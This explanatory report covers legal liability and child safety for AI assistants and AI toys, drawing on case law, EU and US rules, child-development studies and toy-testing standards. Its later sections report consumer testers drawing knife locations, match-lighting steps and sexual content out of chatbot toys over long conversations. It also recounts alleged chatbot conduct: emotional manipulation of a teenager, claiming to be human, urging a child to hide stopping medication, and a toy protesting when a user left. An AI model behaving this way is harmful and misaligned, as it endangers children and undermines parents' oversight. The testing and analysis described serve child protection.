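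OpenAI was still contesting the classification in October 2026, when it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing among other things that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The first rulings on whether ChatGPT is a product may well come in cases about adults. Only two of the eight suits described in the motion that led to the coordinated California proceedings concern minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Those rulings will apply to children as well, since the user's age has no bearing on whether software is a product.

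### Speech and platform immunity

Character Technologies' main defence was the First Amendment, which protects the right to receive speech as well as to produce it. Conway let the company invoke its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller defend the rights of young men who wanted to buy beer. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the app's output was speech at that stage. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but in her view it had not explained what made them alike. A game's writers choose the ideas it conveys, and it is less clear that anyone chooses what a language model writes.

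TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues the other side. Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* also raises the practical worry that developers facing broad liability will restrict what their models can discuss, starting with some of the information users find most useful. That lost usefulness is u in the risk-utility formula. The worry is serious if a provider could be held liable for giving an adult accurate facts about medicines. It is much weaker when the claim is that an app needed a button for reporting problems. Age checks fall somewhere in between, because they can keep adults from lawful speech.

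Eric Goldman, a law professor who often writes about internet liability, thinks early victories such as Garcia's may give plaintiffs false hope. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he also says plaintiffs' lawyers may overrun the AI industry. Garcia's case settled before either possibility was tested.

Social media companies have a further defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, such as a dangerous dare that a stranger posts on Instagram. The defence fits an assistant less well, as Boies Schiller Flexner point out, because an assistant generates its own sentences. A provider could reply that its model learned from other people's writing, but that argument is hard to sustain when the sentence is new. Character.AI is a slightly harder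 case because users can create characters for others, though Garcia alleged that even these characters relied mainly on the company's own programming and training data.

Even where Section 230 applies, it may not protect a company from going to trial. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the section can provide a defence to liability but not immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. Meta settled with state attorneys general that month. Bernard and Hendrix observe that many of the claims eight states brought against OpenAI in October are similar to the ones Meta had just resolved.

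### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has settled in legislation much of what American courts are still arguing about. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's phone or on a company's servers, and its preamble mentions AI systems. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An assistant launched earlier stays under the 1985 rules until its provider substantially modifies it. A major new model might count as such a modification, but courts will have to decide how large a change must be to qualify.

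Liability under the directive is strict, so an injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a court must consider, among other things, the product's reasonably foreseeable use. According to the preamble, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the foreseeable behaviour of children. A European court would therefore start roughly where the Texas court ended up in the lighter case, but the injured person would not have to prove a safer alternative design, as Texas requires. The court would give some weight to the provider's stated age limit as part of how the product is presented, but the limit could not make children's behaviour unforeseeable.

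The directive also covers medically recognised damage to psychological health, which could include diagnosed depression or an eating disorder but not ordinary unhappiness. American product liability law developed around physical injuries, and courts there have been more cautious about purely psychological harm. A 13-year-old who developed an eating disorder after months of diet advice from an assistant would therefore have a clearer route to compensation in Europe, provided she could show that the advice caused it.

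That is a demanding condition, since eating disorders have many causes. The directive helps claimants in two ways. A court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, which matters when the provider holds the conversations. And if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that the defect, the causal link or both are likely, the court must presume what the claimant has shown to be likely. The provider can try to rebut the presumption.

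European law still distinguishes design from expression, because the preamble excludes mere information, such as the contents of an e-book. A 2021 case under the old directive involved an Austrian newspaper that mistakenly advised readers with rheumatic pain to apply grated horseradish for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product.

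If an assistant gave the same advice, its provider would surely cite the horseradish case. The injured user could reasonably reply that a newspaper with a wrong column has no physical defect, but an assistant's software is meant to give answers, so it works badly when those answers are dangerous. European courts have not yet chosen between these arguments.

### What makes something a children's product

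Even where an assistant is a product, it need not be a children's product. Under the US statute, that term covers only consumer products "designed or intended primarily" for children aged 12 or under. The label brings limits on lead, laboratory testing and tracking labels. Four factors decide whether a product qualifies:

- what the manufacturer states about the intended use, including on a label, if the statement is reasonable;
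- whether the packaging, display, promotion or advertising presents the product as suitable for children of 12 or younger;
- whether consumers commonly recognise it as intended for them;
- the Age Determination Guidelines, in which staff at the Consumer Product Safety Commission match the features of products to what children of different ages can do and enjoy.

When the commission wrote its *Interpretation of "Children's Product"* (2010), several businesses asked it to let the manufacturer's intention override the other factors. The commission refused because the statute requires it to consider all four, and it gives none of them extra weight at the outset. Otherwise a company could avoid the tests by printing "adult collectors only" on a cheap, brightly coloured teddy bear, even if it sold the bear in the toy aisle.

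The word "primarily" keeps the category small. Pots, pans and keys are general-use products even though toddlers love them. A product is not a children's product if teenagers or adults are at least as likely as younger children to use it, but it probably is one if children use it and teenagers lose interest in it. The commission first proposed considering foreseeable misuse as well, but dropped it from the final rule after accepting that manufacturers may find such misuse hard to determine.

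The test for a children's product is therefore narrower than the liability rules in the previous section, but other rules can still protect children from products that don't meet it. A cigarette lighter is not a children's product and need not meet the lead limits for one, but a separate rule requires it to be hard for a child to operate.

The four factors probably do not apply to a standalone assistant, because the statute covers "articles", but they work quite well as an analogy. The commission distinguishes a nappy, which a baby uses, from a nappy bag, which a parent uses for the baby. A bedtime-story generator that a father operates is like the bag, while a storytelling character that his daughter talks to is like the nappy. A child can use a product without touching it. A mobile above a cot qualifies because the baby watches it.

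### Three audience tests from online law

Online law has its own ways of deciding which services must protect children. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) restricts the collection of data from children under 13. It applies to a service in either of two situations.

A service can fall under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act because it, or part of it, is *directed to children*. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the act, considers factors such as subject matter, cartoon characters, music, language and advertising, and evidence about the actual and intended audience. Children need not be the main audience. A service that targets them alongside older users has a "mixed audience", and may ask users their ages and apply the act's protections only to those who say they are under 13.

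The other is that the company has *actual knowledge* that it is collecting data from a child under 13. A general service has no duty to investigate. It gains that knowledge if, for instance, a girl enters her real birth date at sign-up or her mother writes in to complain. Companies therefore have a reason not to check users' ages. The rule is harder to apply to an assistant, because a boy may type that he is ten into a conversation that no employee will ever read. It is unclear whether the company then "knows" his age, or what it knows when its own software estimates that he is 80% likely to be under 13.

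The test in British law is whether a service is *likely to be accessed by children*, meaning anyone under 18. The phrase appears in the Information Commissioner's code on designing services for children, which covers their data, and in the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers harmful content. Under the act, a service meets the test if a significant number of its users are children, or if it is of a kind likely to attract a significant number. The test depends on evidence of who uses the service, not on the company's intended audience. A provider can conclude that children cannot access the service only if it verifies or estimates ages in a way that normally keeps them out.

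The act as passed in 2023 covered services on which users share content and services that search the web, so it did not cover some one-to-one chatbots, regardless of who used them. The commissioner's code is broader and includes connected toys.

### Four examples

The table covers a general assistant with a minimum age of 13, a homework tutor for pupils aged 9 to 16, a role-play app whose users must tick a box to say they are 18, and a talking bear for ages 4 to 8. It leaves out the point about "articles" and, for Britain, uses only the audience test.

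| Example | Product? | Children's product (US, 12 or younger) | Directed to children (COPPA, under 13) | Actual knowledge (COPPA, under 13) | Likely to be accessed (UK, under 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | Disputed in US, yes in EU | No | Probably not | Only of users whose age it learns | Yes |
| Homework tutor | Disputed in US, yes in EU | No | Yes, mixed audience | Yes, if pupils give their age | Yes |
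| Role-play app | Disputed in US, yes in EU | No | Probably not | Only of users whose age it learns | Yes |
| Talking bear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes |

The tutor's classification depends on the word "primarily". It serves children aged 9 to 12 and teenagers aged 13 to 16. If the two groups use it equally, it is a general-use product, even though all its intended users are minors. COPPA still applies because the company targets nine-year-olds, even if they are not its main audience. A version for ages 6 to 12, with a cartoon owl, would also meet the children's-product test.

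The tests' results differ most for the role-play app. Suppose it has a million British users, 5% of them minors, mostly aged 15 or 16. It is clearly not primarily for children of 12 or younger. COPPA probably does not apply, unless the company learns that a particular user is under 13, or the characters and advertising turn out to appeal to young children. But the app meets the British test, because 50,000 minors is a significant number by any ordinary reading and having users tick a box does not keep them out.

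The American tests also would not have covered the two boys in the best-known lawsuits. Sewell Setzer was 14 and Adam Raine was 16, both too old to count as children under COPPA or the children's-product statute. Their families had to rely on liability law, which has no such age limit.

The British test suits the argument from foreseeable use much better, because it depends on who uses the product. But so many minors use popular assistants that the test covers almost all of them, and it does little to separate a spreadsheet helper from a chatbot that plays a flirtatious vampire. The American tests at least single out the talking bear. Yet the bear and a general assistant may run on the same model, and a six-year-old who asks both whether the dog is in heaven may get the same reply. Only the bear counts as a children's product under the American tests, because of how it looks, how it is packaged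 and where it is sold.

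## How children use and misunderstand conversational machines

Testing laboratories pull at a toy bear's eyes because toddlers do, regardless of the advice on the label. For assistants, knowledge of how children behave comes from psychologists and from researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use machines. They have had children tell stories with chatbots, asked them whom they would believe, and surveyed teenagers about what they confide.

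Some of these studies can prove more than others. If researchers decide which design each child uses, they can show that the design caused a reaction. A survey can show that lonely teenagers use chatbots more, but not whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first. A case report, such as a complaint in a lawsuit, can show at most what happened to one child.

Much of the early discussion relied on individual cases. In 2024 Nomisha Kurian, an education researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in *No, Alexa, No!* that chatbots have an "empathy gap". They produce fluent, sympathetic language but may respond badly to a child's feelings or unusual way of speaking, and children are more likely than adults to treat them as confidants. Her title comes from a 2021 incident in which a ten-year-old asked Amazon's voice assistant for a challenge and it suggested touching a coin to a live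 plug. The girl's mother was in the room and shouted at it. Kurian drew up 28 questions for designers, teachers and others to ask about a system, but she ran no experiment, and the systems she discussed are now several generations old. Later researchers have tested parts of her argument, especially her claims about how children see the machine.

### Person, friend or machine

In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) had 23 children aged five and six make up stories with Fluffo, a cartoon red panda that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each child also told a story with a parent, and then one with both. An interviewer then asked the children yes-or-no questions about what Fluffo and the parent could do. The children credited their parents with more human abilities overall, but they gave Fluffo fairly high scores for seeing, hearing, understanding and learning.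 Children who saw Fluffo as more human did not take more turns in the conversation.

Some of these answers are not really mistakes. Fluffo did receive the children's speech through a microphone, and the researchers had introduced it as a character from the nearby mountains, so a child who said yes may have been playing along. The sample was tiny and entirely white, and a researcher checked each of Fluffo's lines before the child heard it. Only 18 children had usable brain recordings, and among them, those who thought Fluffo could see and hear showed more activity in a region involved in thinking about other minds when they were alone with it, and less when a parent joined in. That might mean parents help children make sense of the chatbot, but a much larger study is needed to test this.

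*Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of people under 18 using chatbots built on large language models. Anthropomorphism means attributing human feelings, intentions or knowledge to something that isn't human. In 20 of the studies, children formed a social tie with the chatbot, treating it as anything from a teammate or teacher to a close friend or parent. Some children explained the chatbot's silences by saying it was tired, hungry or dead.

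In ten studies, the chatbots were nonhuman characters such as an emu, a tree or a lagoon, and children still treated them as having intentions. Jayathilake and Ma conclude that conversation alone can be enough to cause this, so giving an assistant a robot's face may do little to prevent it. This is a problem for the American test of what counts as a children's product, which looks at packaging and promotion.

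Few children simply believe the machine is a person. In eight studies, children held two views at once. A child could explain that people had programmed the chatbot and then ask it whether it was happy. Adults do something similar when they swear at a printer, although a printer, unlike a chatbot, doesn't answer.

How these views change with age is less certain than the review suggests. Jayathilake and Ma report that children of all ages make friends with chatbots, that children begin to confide in them and to recognise disclaimers such as "As an AI language model" in middle childhood, and that romantic attachment appears only in adolescence. But the romance finding comes from a single study. They also counted studies that covered a wide range of ages under every stage included. Few studies included children under six, so researchers may not have looked for the behaviours missing from that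 group. Most of the studies lasted only a session or two, too short to show how a friendship with a chatbot develops.

Some evidence on teenagers' longer relationships with AI comes from qualitative studies reviewed in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026). These studies describe adolescents and young adults who became attached to AI, felt distress without it, lost sleep and had trouble cutting down. They do not show how common such dependence is. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, warns that tailored replies, memory of personal details and a stable personality can strengthen attachment. It recommends that companion chatbots never express jealousy or distress when a user leaves.

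### Whom young children believe

*How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants* (Haber, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 310 children aged four to six. Each child saw a picture of the voice assistant they knew best, such as Alexa or Siri, alongside a picture of "a child like you" in the first experiment or a teacher in the second. They chose whom to ask five science questions, such as how fish breathe underwater.

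The experimenter then read out two answers to each question. One gave a real explanation, such as that fish take in water through their gills and absorb oxygen from it. The other was circular, saying only that fish breathe under the water and do not live on land. For half the children the device always gave the real explanation, and for the other half the person did.

In both experiments the children preferred to ask the device and preferred its answers. They tended to call the device's explanations good even when they were circular, but rated the teacher's as good only when they were real explanations. When asked who was better at answering science questions, the children favoured the device if it had given the real explanations and split about evenly if the teacher had. Six-year-olds leaned towards the teacher more than four-year-olds did.

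A four-year-old can reasonably think that Alexa knows more about rain than another four-year-old does, but it is worrying that the quality of the device's answer mattered so little. Still, the comparison favoured the device, because each child already knew it, while the peer and the teacher were strangers in photographs. No child talked to a device, and the bad answers were uninformative rather than false, so the experiments do not show whether a five-year-old would believe an assistant that called a poisonous berry safe.

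Somewhat older children are more selective about which machines they trust. In three studies, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, showed 287 children aged six to nine pictures of identical-looking robots described as having different abilities. For factual questions, the children trusted a robot that could think over one that had feelings, but in a social situation they showed no such preference. Their opinions of the different robots began to diverge between the ages of seven and eight.

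There is less evidence about whether teenagers follow a machine's advice. Nagata and colleagues describe research in which adolescents took more risks after meeting an avatar that encouraged risk-taking, and fewer after meeting one that discouraged it. An avatar in a risk-taking task differs greatly from an assistant that someone has confided in for months, but the result suggests that an assistant could make a teenager safer as well as less safe.

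### What young people confide

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 about whether they had ever sought a chatbot's advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. After adjustment to match the population, the share who had was 19%, up from 13% in a similar survey a year earlier. The unadjusted shares were 10% among those aged 12 to 14, 19% among those aged 15 to 17, and 25% among those aged 18 to 21.

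Of those who had asked for such advice, 63% had told nobody. About 28% had told a friend, and 16% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. These figures include young adults, but the share who told someone did not differ significantly between age groups. The youngest group contained only 23 users, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference. Its completion rate was also only 58%, so those who answered may not be typical.

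In several of the studies that Jayathilake and Ma reviewed, children said the chatbot would not judge them, which may be why some confided in it instead of a person. They shared secrets and family conflicts, and a few disclosed suicidal thoughts. If a provider promises to alert a parent, some teenagers may stop confiding, though nobody in these studies measured how many.

Surveys depend on what young people remember and will admit, so researchers have begun to check the answers by recording what users type. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, for example, collected keystrokes from young people's chatbot apps. This avoids faulty memory but requires families to accept a good deal of surveillance.

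### Reminders that the assistant is not human

California already requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users they know are minors that they are talking to AI (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026). During a continuing conversation, operators must also, by default, repeat this at least every three hours and suggest a break. A 14-year-old who chats for two hours every night might never see the repeated reminder.

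Telling children that a machine has no mind can change their first impression of it. In the first of Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi's studies, 95 children rated how much they wanted to be friends with each robot, from 0 to 3. A robot described as unable to feel or understand anything scored 1.2, while robots with some human ability scored 2.2 to 2.4. An AI assistant answers questions, however, so a child may not believe that it understands nothing. A realistic reminder would say only that it has no feelings. But the children were almost as keen to befriend a robot that could think as one that could feel love, although the researchers had not told them outright that the thinking robot lacked feelings.

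The best evidence on early teenagers comes from Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*. They recruited 284 parents, each with a child aged 11 to 15, and had them read two conversations about a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot used warm, first-person language and promised to always listen. In the other, it said that AI does not have feelings and gave similar advice more impersonally. The children rated both chatbots from 1 to 5.

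| Children's ratings | Warm style | Plain style with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Seems human | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Can be trusted | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

When asked which chatbot they would rather use, 67% of the children chose the warm one, 14% chose the plain one and 19% liked both equally. These figures leave out 31 children who were unsure or wanted neither. Parents were more cautious, but 53% still chose the warm one for their child.

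The researchers conclude that the plain style reduced closeness while remaining about as helpful. The claim about helpfulness is doubtful, because the gap in helpfulness was 0.41 points, which is larger than the gap in trust and only narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The plain conversation also had both a disclaimer and a cooler tone, so the experiment does not show how children would react to a chatbot that said it has no feelings but was still kind about the group project. The children were also reading someone else's conversation rather than confiding in a chatbot themselves.

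Children who preferred the warm style reported more anxiety than those who preferred the plain one, and their parents reported poorer family relationships. The anxiety difference was about six points on a scale with a standard deviation of ten. This estimate is rough because only about 35 children preferred the plain style, and there was no clear difference in depression. Still, a warm chatbot would plausibly appeal most to children who get less warmth elsewhere. These children may benefit most from it, but they may also be harmed most if they come to depend on it.

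Researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo think that requiring chatbots to remind users they aren't human could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* summarises their February 2026 opinion paper. They argue that people in relationships with chatbots already know they are talking to a machine, and that many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human. Reminding isolated people that their only support is a machine could make them feel more alone and, the researchers fear, could at worst encourage suicidal thoughts. Their evidence for the suicide risk includes the last message of one young person who died, which isn't enough to estimate that risk.

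Their first point is the stronger one. A reminder can correct a five-year-old who thinks someone is inside the tablet, but a 15-year-old already knows it is a machine. Nobody appears to have tested whether repeated reminders reduce attachment among minors who have used an AI companion for months, so California's rule and the case against it both rest on plausible guesses.

### Evidence of harm

There is good evidence that a chatbot's design can increase attachment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a several-week experiment on people in general, not children. Relationship-seeking AI raised users' scores for feeling understood by about ten percentage points, for distress at separation by six, and for reliance and self-disclosure by two to three each. But attachment is not itself an injury, and there is little causal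 evidence of effects beyond it.

No study described here shows that ordinary use of an assistant causes depression, loneliness or suicide among minors, and none rules it out. The review by Nagata and colleagues found mostly cross-sectional studies, which measure everything at a single point in time. People who use AI for emotional support tend to have more depression and anxiety, while those who use it for learning generally do not. In one study the review cites, which followed Chinese adolescents over time, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. That finding favours the providers, but one study from one country is not conclusive, and an average result can miss serious harm to a few adolescents.

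The case reports are much more alarming. The California committee lists the case of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who died by suicide in November 2023. Her family alleges that Character.AI's chatbots manipulated her emotions and encouraged her to isolate herself. The committee also quotes a letter from 42 state attorneys general relaying parents' reports, including reports of chatbots that claimed to be human and to feel abandoned, and of one that told a child how to hide that they had stopped taking prescribed medication. These are allegations, and they don't show how often such conversations occur.

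Some problems with assistants would matter even without proof of lasting damage. A loose eye on a toy bear is a defect even if no child has choked on it. If an assistant tells a child to hide a medical decision from their parents, the provider does not need a long-term study to know it should fix this. Evidence of cause and effect matters more for features such as warmth and memory, because these may help many of the children who like them.

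### Measured benefits

*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on users in general, finds stronger evidence of benefits from therapeutic chatbots that guide people through structured exercises than from open-ended companions. Therapeutic chatbots can reduce symptoms in the short term. Jayathilake and Ma cite an earlier review that found a moderate reduction in depressive symptoms among young people. These results do not transfer directly to ChatGPT or Character.AI, because therapeutic chatbots are usually much more tightly controlled.

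Of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, 92% told McBain and colleagues that it was at least somewhat helpful. Only a quarter said it was very helpful, and the chatbots' flattery may have raised the ratings. In the unadjusted data, 29% of these users had also discussed their mental health with a doctor in the previous six months, compared with 21% of everyone else, so they were not avoiding doctors more than others were. For the remaining 71%, the chatbot may have been a first step towards help or a substitute for it.

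A chatbot's effect on learning depends on its design. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand Turkish high school students practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutoring version that gave hints, or with neither. The ordinary chatbot raised marks during practice by 48%, and the tutor raised them by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutor did about as well as that group. In this case, the safer design avoided most of the harm to learning without making the product less useful to students.

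There is least evidence for the use of chatbots to practise conversation. Kim, Xie and Yang cite interviews in which parents said a shy child could use a chatbot to rehearse a difficult talk without embarrassment. It is reasonable to hope this helps, but none of these studies measured whether children who rehearsed this way later spoke more easily to classmates.

### Hazards by age

The evidence supports different hazards at different ages, some of them much more firmly than others.

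| Age | Hazard | Best evidence | Do adults share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young children, about 4 to 9 | Believing that the assistant sees and understands as a person does | One very small study and a review | Partly |
| Young children, about 4 to 9 | Accepting an empty explanation because a device gave it | Two experiments at ages 4 to 6, using pictures of voice assistants | Not tested in these studies |
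| Early teenagers, about 11 to 14 | Feeling close to a warm chatbot and trusting it more | One experiment with written conversations | Yes |
| Older teenagers, 15 to 17 | Confiding distress to a chatbot and telling nobody | A national survey | Yes, at least those aged 18 to 21 |
| Older teenagers, 15 to 17 | Dependence or romantic attachment | Qualitative studies, and one study that found romantic attachment | Yes |

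The age limits are approximate, and a hazard does not disappear as soon as a child passes one. Young teenagers also confide in chatbots, though less often than older teenagers.

Adults face most of the same hazards as teenagers. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* describes mixed results for AI companions. In a large study of Japanese adults, companion use was associated with higher well-being, especially among lonely people, but other research links heavy use to loneliness and dependence. Flattery is another hazard. The California committee cites an experiment in which a single conversation with an overly agreeable AI left people more convinced that they were right in a dispute and less willing to resolve it.

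Age matters most for the youngest users, who may not understand a disclaimer or notice when an answer lacks substance. Among teenagers, loneliness and anxiety may matter more than age. An isolated 19-year-old could be at greater risk from a companion chatbot than a contented 15-year-old. A provider that knew their ages would still not know which one needed protection.

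## Toy standards that test what children actually do

Toy safety standards use knowledge of how children behave to set tests that any laboratory can repeat. American regulators call these "use and abuse" tests, where "abuse" means a child chewing, throwing or twisting a toy. ASTM, a standards organisation, publishes the main American toy standard. According to the introduction to the *Standard Consumer Safety Specification for Toy Safety* (2016), the standard cannot replace parental supervision but should reduce accidents from normal use and "reasonably foreseeable abuse".

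### Dropping, biting, twisting and pulling

The Code of Federal Regulations (2021), which collects the rules of American federal agencies, has separate test methods for three age bands: up to 18 months, over 18 and up to 36 months, and over 36 and up to 96 months (eight years).

Suppose a laboratory receives a box of teddy bears made for two-year-olds. It keeps them at about 23°C for at least four hours so that cold from delivery doesn't affect the results. A technician drops one bear four times from three feet onto vinyl tile over concrete, and examines it after each fall. The technician then clamps a second bear's plastic eye and twists it up to half a turn in each direction, holding it for ten seconds each time. The same eye then has to withstand a pull of 15 pounds, first straight out and then sideways. If part of a third bear would fit between a toddler's teeth, two metal plates close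 on it with a force that rises to 50 pounds.

The main values for the youngest age group come from *Test methods for simulating use and abuse of toys and other articles* in the Code of Federal Regulations, and those for toddlers come from the equivalent section. A third section covers older children.

| Test | Up to 18 months | Over 18 to 36 months | Over 36 to 96 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 10 times from 4.5 feet | 4 times from 3 feet | 4 times from 3 feet |
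| Bite | 25 pounds | 50 pounds | 100 pounds |
| Twist (torque) | 2 inch-pounds | 3 inch-pounds | 4 inch-pounds |
| Pull (tension) | 10 pounds | 15 pounds | 15 pounds |

The bite and twist tests get stronger with age, but the drop tests get milder. Toys for the youngest children face the hardest drops, probably because babies throw things from high chairs and out of adults' arms.

Afterwards the laboratory checks for hazards that the damage has exposed. If the toy is for children under three, the laboratory checks whether any loose pieces fit in the small-parts cylinder, except those that came off in the bite test. Toys for children under eight must also have no hazardous sharp points or edges, except for a few that the toy needs to work, such as the needle of a toy sewing machine.

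If a technician could twist or pull a part in more than one direction, the regulation requires the most severe one. A toy's eye that holds when pulled straight but tears out sideways fails. In the American drop test, the toy lands at random. In Europe, the technician chooses the harshest angle but drops the toy only five times, from 85 centimetres, according to the Hong Kong Standards and Testing Centre's *Abuse Test Parameters for Physical and Mechanical Test*. Searching for the worst case and repeating a test at random are both reasonable ways to find a weakness, and an assistant needs both kinds of test.

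The laboratory uses a new sample for every test except the pull test, which it performs on the toy it has just twisted, because a child who has loosened a toy's eye by twisting it is likely to pull it next.

### Why a higher age label doesn't rescue a toy

Age grading means deciding which ages a toy suits, and therefore which tests it must pass. A manufacturer might want to grade a toy too high, because the ban on small parts applies only to toys for children under three. A company whose stuffed bear has weakly attached eyes could print "ages 3 and up" on the tag and hope to avoid the ban.

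A manufacturer cannot avoid the rules for young children just by labeling a toy for older ones. As in the test for a children's product, a label counts only if it is reasonable, and the small-parts rule lists stuffed animals among the things that children under three use. The use-and-abuse rules also keep manufacturers from benefiting by leaving the age off. A toy suitable for children under eight must undergo the most stringent tests if it has no clear age label, or if its label conflicts with its marketing or with how children customarily use such toys. The same tests apply to a toy whose stated age range spans more than one band.

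An assistant's minimum age of 13 would look weak under this approach, because so many younger children use assistants. But the comparison with toys is limited, because an assistant that passed a test designed for seven-year-olds might be of little use to a 16-year-old asking about contraception, whereas a teddy bear that passes the toddler tests is just as good for a seven-year-old.

The toy tests rest on four principles that a tester could apply to an assistant:

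| Principle | With a toy bear | With an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Test behaviour, not instructions | Pull the eyes, whatever the leaflet advises | Ask what children ask, whatever the terms of use allow |
| Test by age band | Use a toddler's bite for a toddler's toy | Write separate questions for a 7-year-old and a 15-year-old |
| Test the worst plausible case | Pull in the direction that does most damage | Try the wording and the order of questions most likely to get a bad answer |
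| Judge the product after stress | Look for loose parts after twisting and pulling | Judge the answers late in a long conversation |

No American law requires an AI assistant to pass tests like these. Even a talking toy bear has to pass only the physical tests, so consumer groups have begun testing what such toys say.

### What AI toys told the testers

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, has published a yearly survey of dangerous toys for four decades. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four toys with built-in chatbots and tested three, because the fourth could not stay connected to the internet. The three were Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy; Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio; and Miko 3, a small robot with a screen. The researchers set the age to five on any toy that had an age setting. They asked the toys about dangerous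 household objects, sex, drugs and violence, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour.

Early in a conversation, all three toys tended to avoid questions about mature topics or refer the child to an adult, although Kumma often gave some information first. They did less well with questions about where to find dangerous objects. Kumma told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. Miko 3 gave likely places for matches and plastic bags, and Grok did so only for plastic bags.

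The toys differed more clearly in the longer conversations. Grok still refused to talk about weapons, even during a pretend Viking adventure. Miko 3 retained little of what the user had said from one prompt to the next, so its conversations were unlikely to drift. Kumma, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, discussed sexual practices in detail and brought up ones the researcher had not mentioned.

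A manufacturer could object that a researcher introduced the sexual topics, and in one conversation kept returning to them, which few five-year-olds would do. Murray and colleagues accept that a child is unlikely to ask such questions in the same way. This part of the test is more like using pliers on a teddy bear than pulling it with a toddler's strength. But curious children do ask where the matches are. A toy that introduces sexual ideas the user hasn't raised is also badly designed, even if few children would ever trigger that response.

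FoloToy suspended sales and, as The National (2025) reports, changed the bear after an internal safety audit. OpenAI temporarily cut off the company's access to its models. Kumma later returned to the market, and the group tested it again for its 2026 report, along with six other toys. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. So it was feasible for FoloToy to make a safer version within a year.

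Two other toys failed. The $120 GoLabs AI Panda listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, marketed for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year in a row, although Alilo had promised a rigorous review after the first. Both toys' filters became less reliable as the conversations went on, as Kumma's had in 2025.

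Common Sense Media tested the AI toys Miko 3, Grem and Bondu for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). It judged 27% of their responses inappropriate for children and rated the overall risk of AI toys "unacceptable", partly because of privacy and emotional attachment. In its accompanying advice, Common Sense Media (2026) recommended that children five and under not have such toys and that parents of children aged 6 to 12 be extremely cautious. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* that NBC News journalists got a plush cat, the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, to describe historical atrocities in graphic detail without much effort.

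These testers had no common pass mark. People can easily agree on whether a bear's eye has come off, but they may disagree on whether a toy fails if it tells a five-year-old that plastic bags are in the kitchen drawer, especially if the child has been asked to fetch one. The result also depends on what is tested. The Miko robot, for example, would pass a test of forbidden topics more easily than a test of emotional pressure. In 2025 it mostly avoided mature subjects, but it sometimes objected when a researcher tried to leave, once saying it would feel very sad.

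Age labels on AI toys are also unreliable. In November 2026, more than 150 child-safety groups and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay, asking them to stop selling the toys. According to Daily Voice, the groups found over 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site. Many listings promoted a toy for children as young as three but showed an age setting of 16 to 18. One plush bunny for ages three and up could connect to ChatGPT, whose terms exclude anyone under 13. In 2025, Kumma had no stated age range. Its seams and eyes would therefore have faced the strictest tests, but no similar rule applied to what it said.

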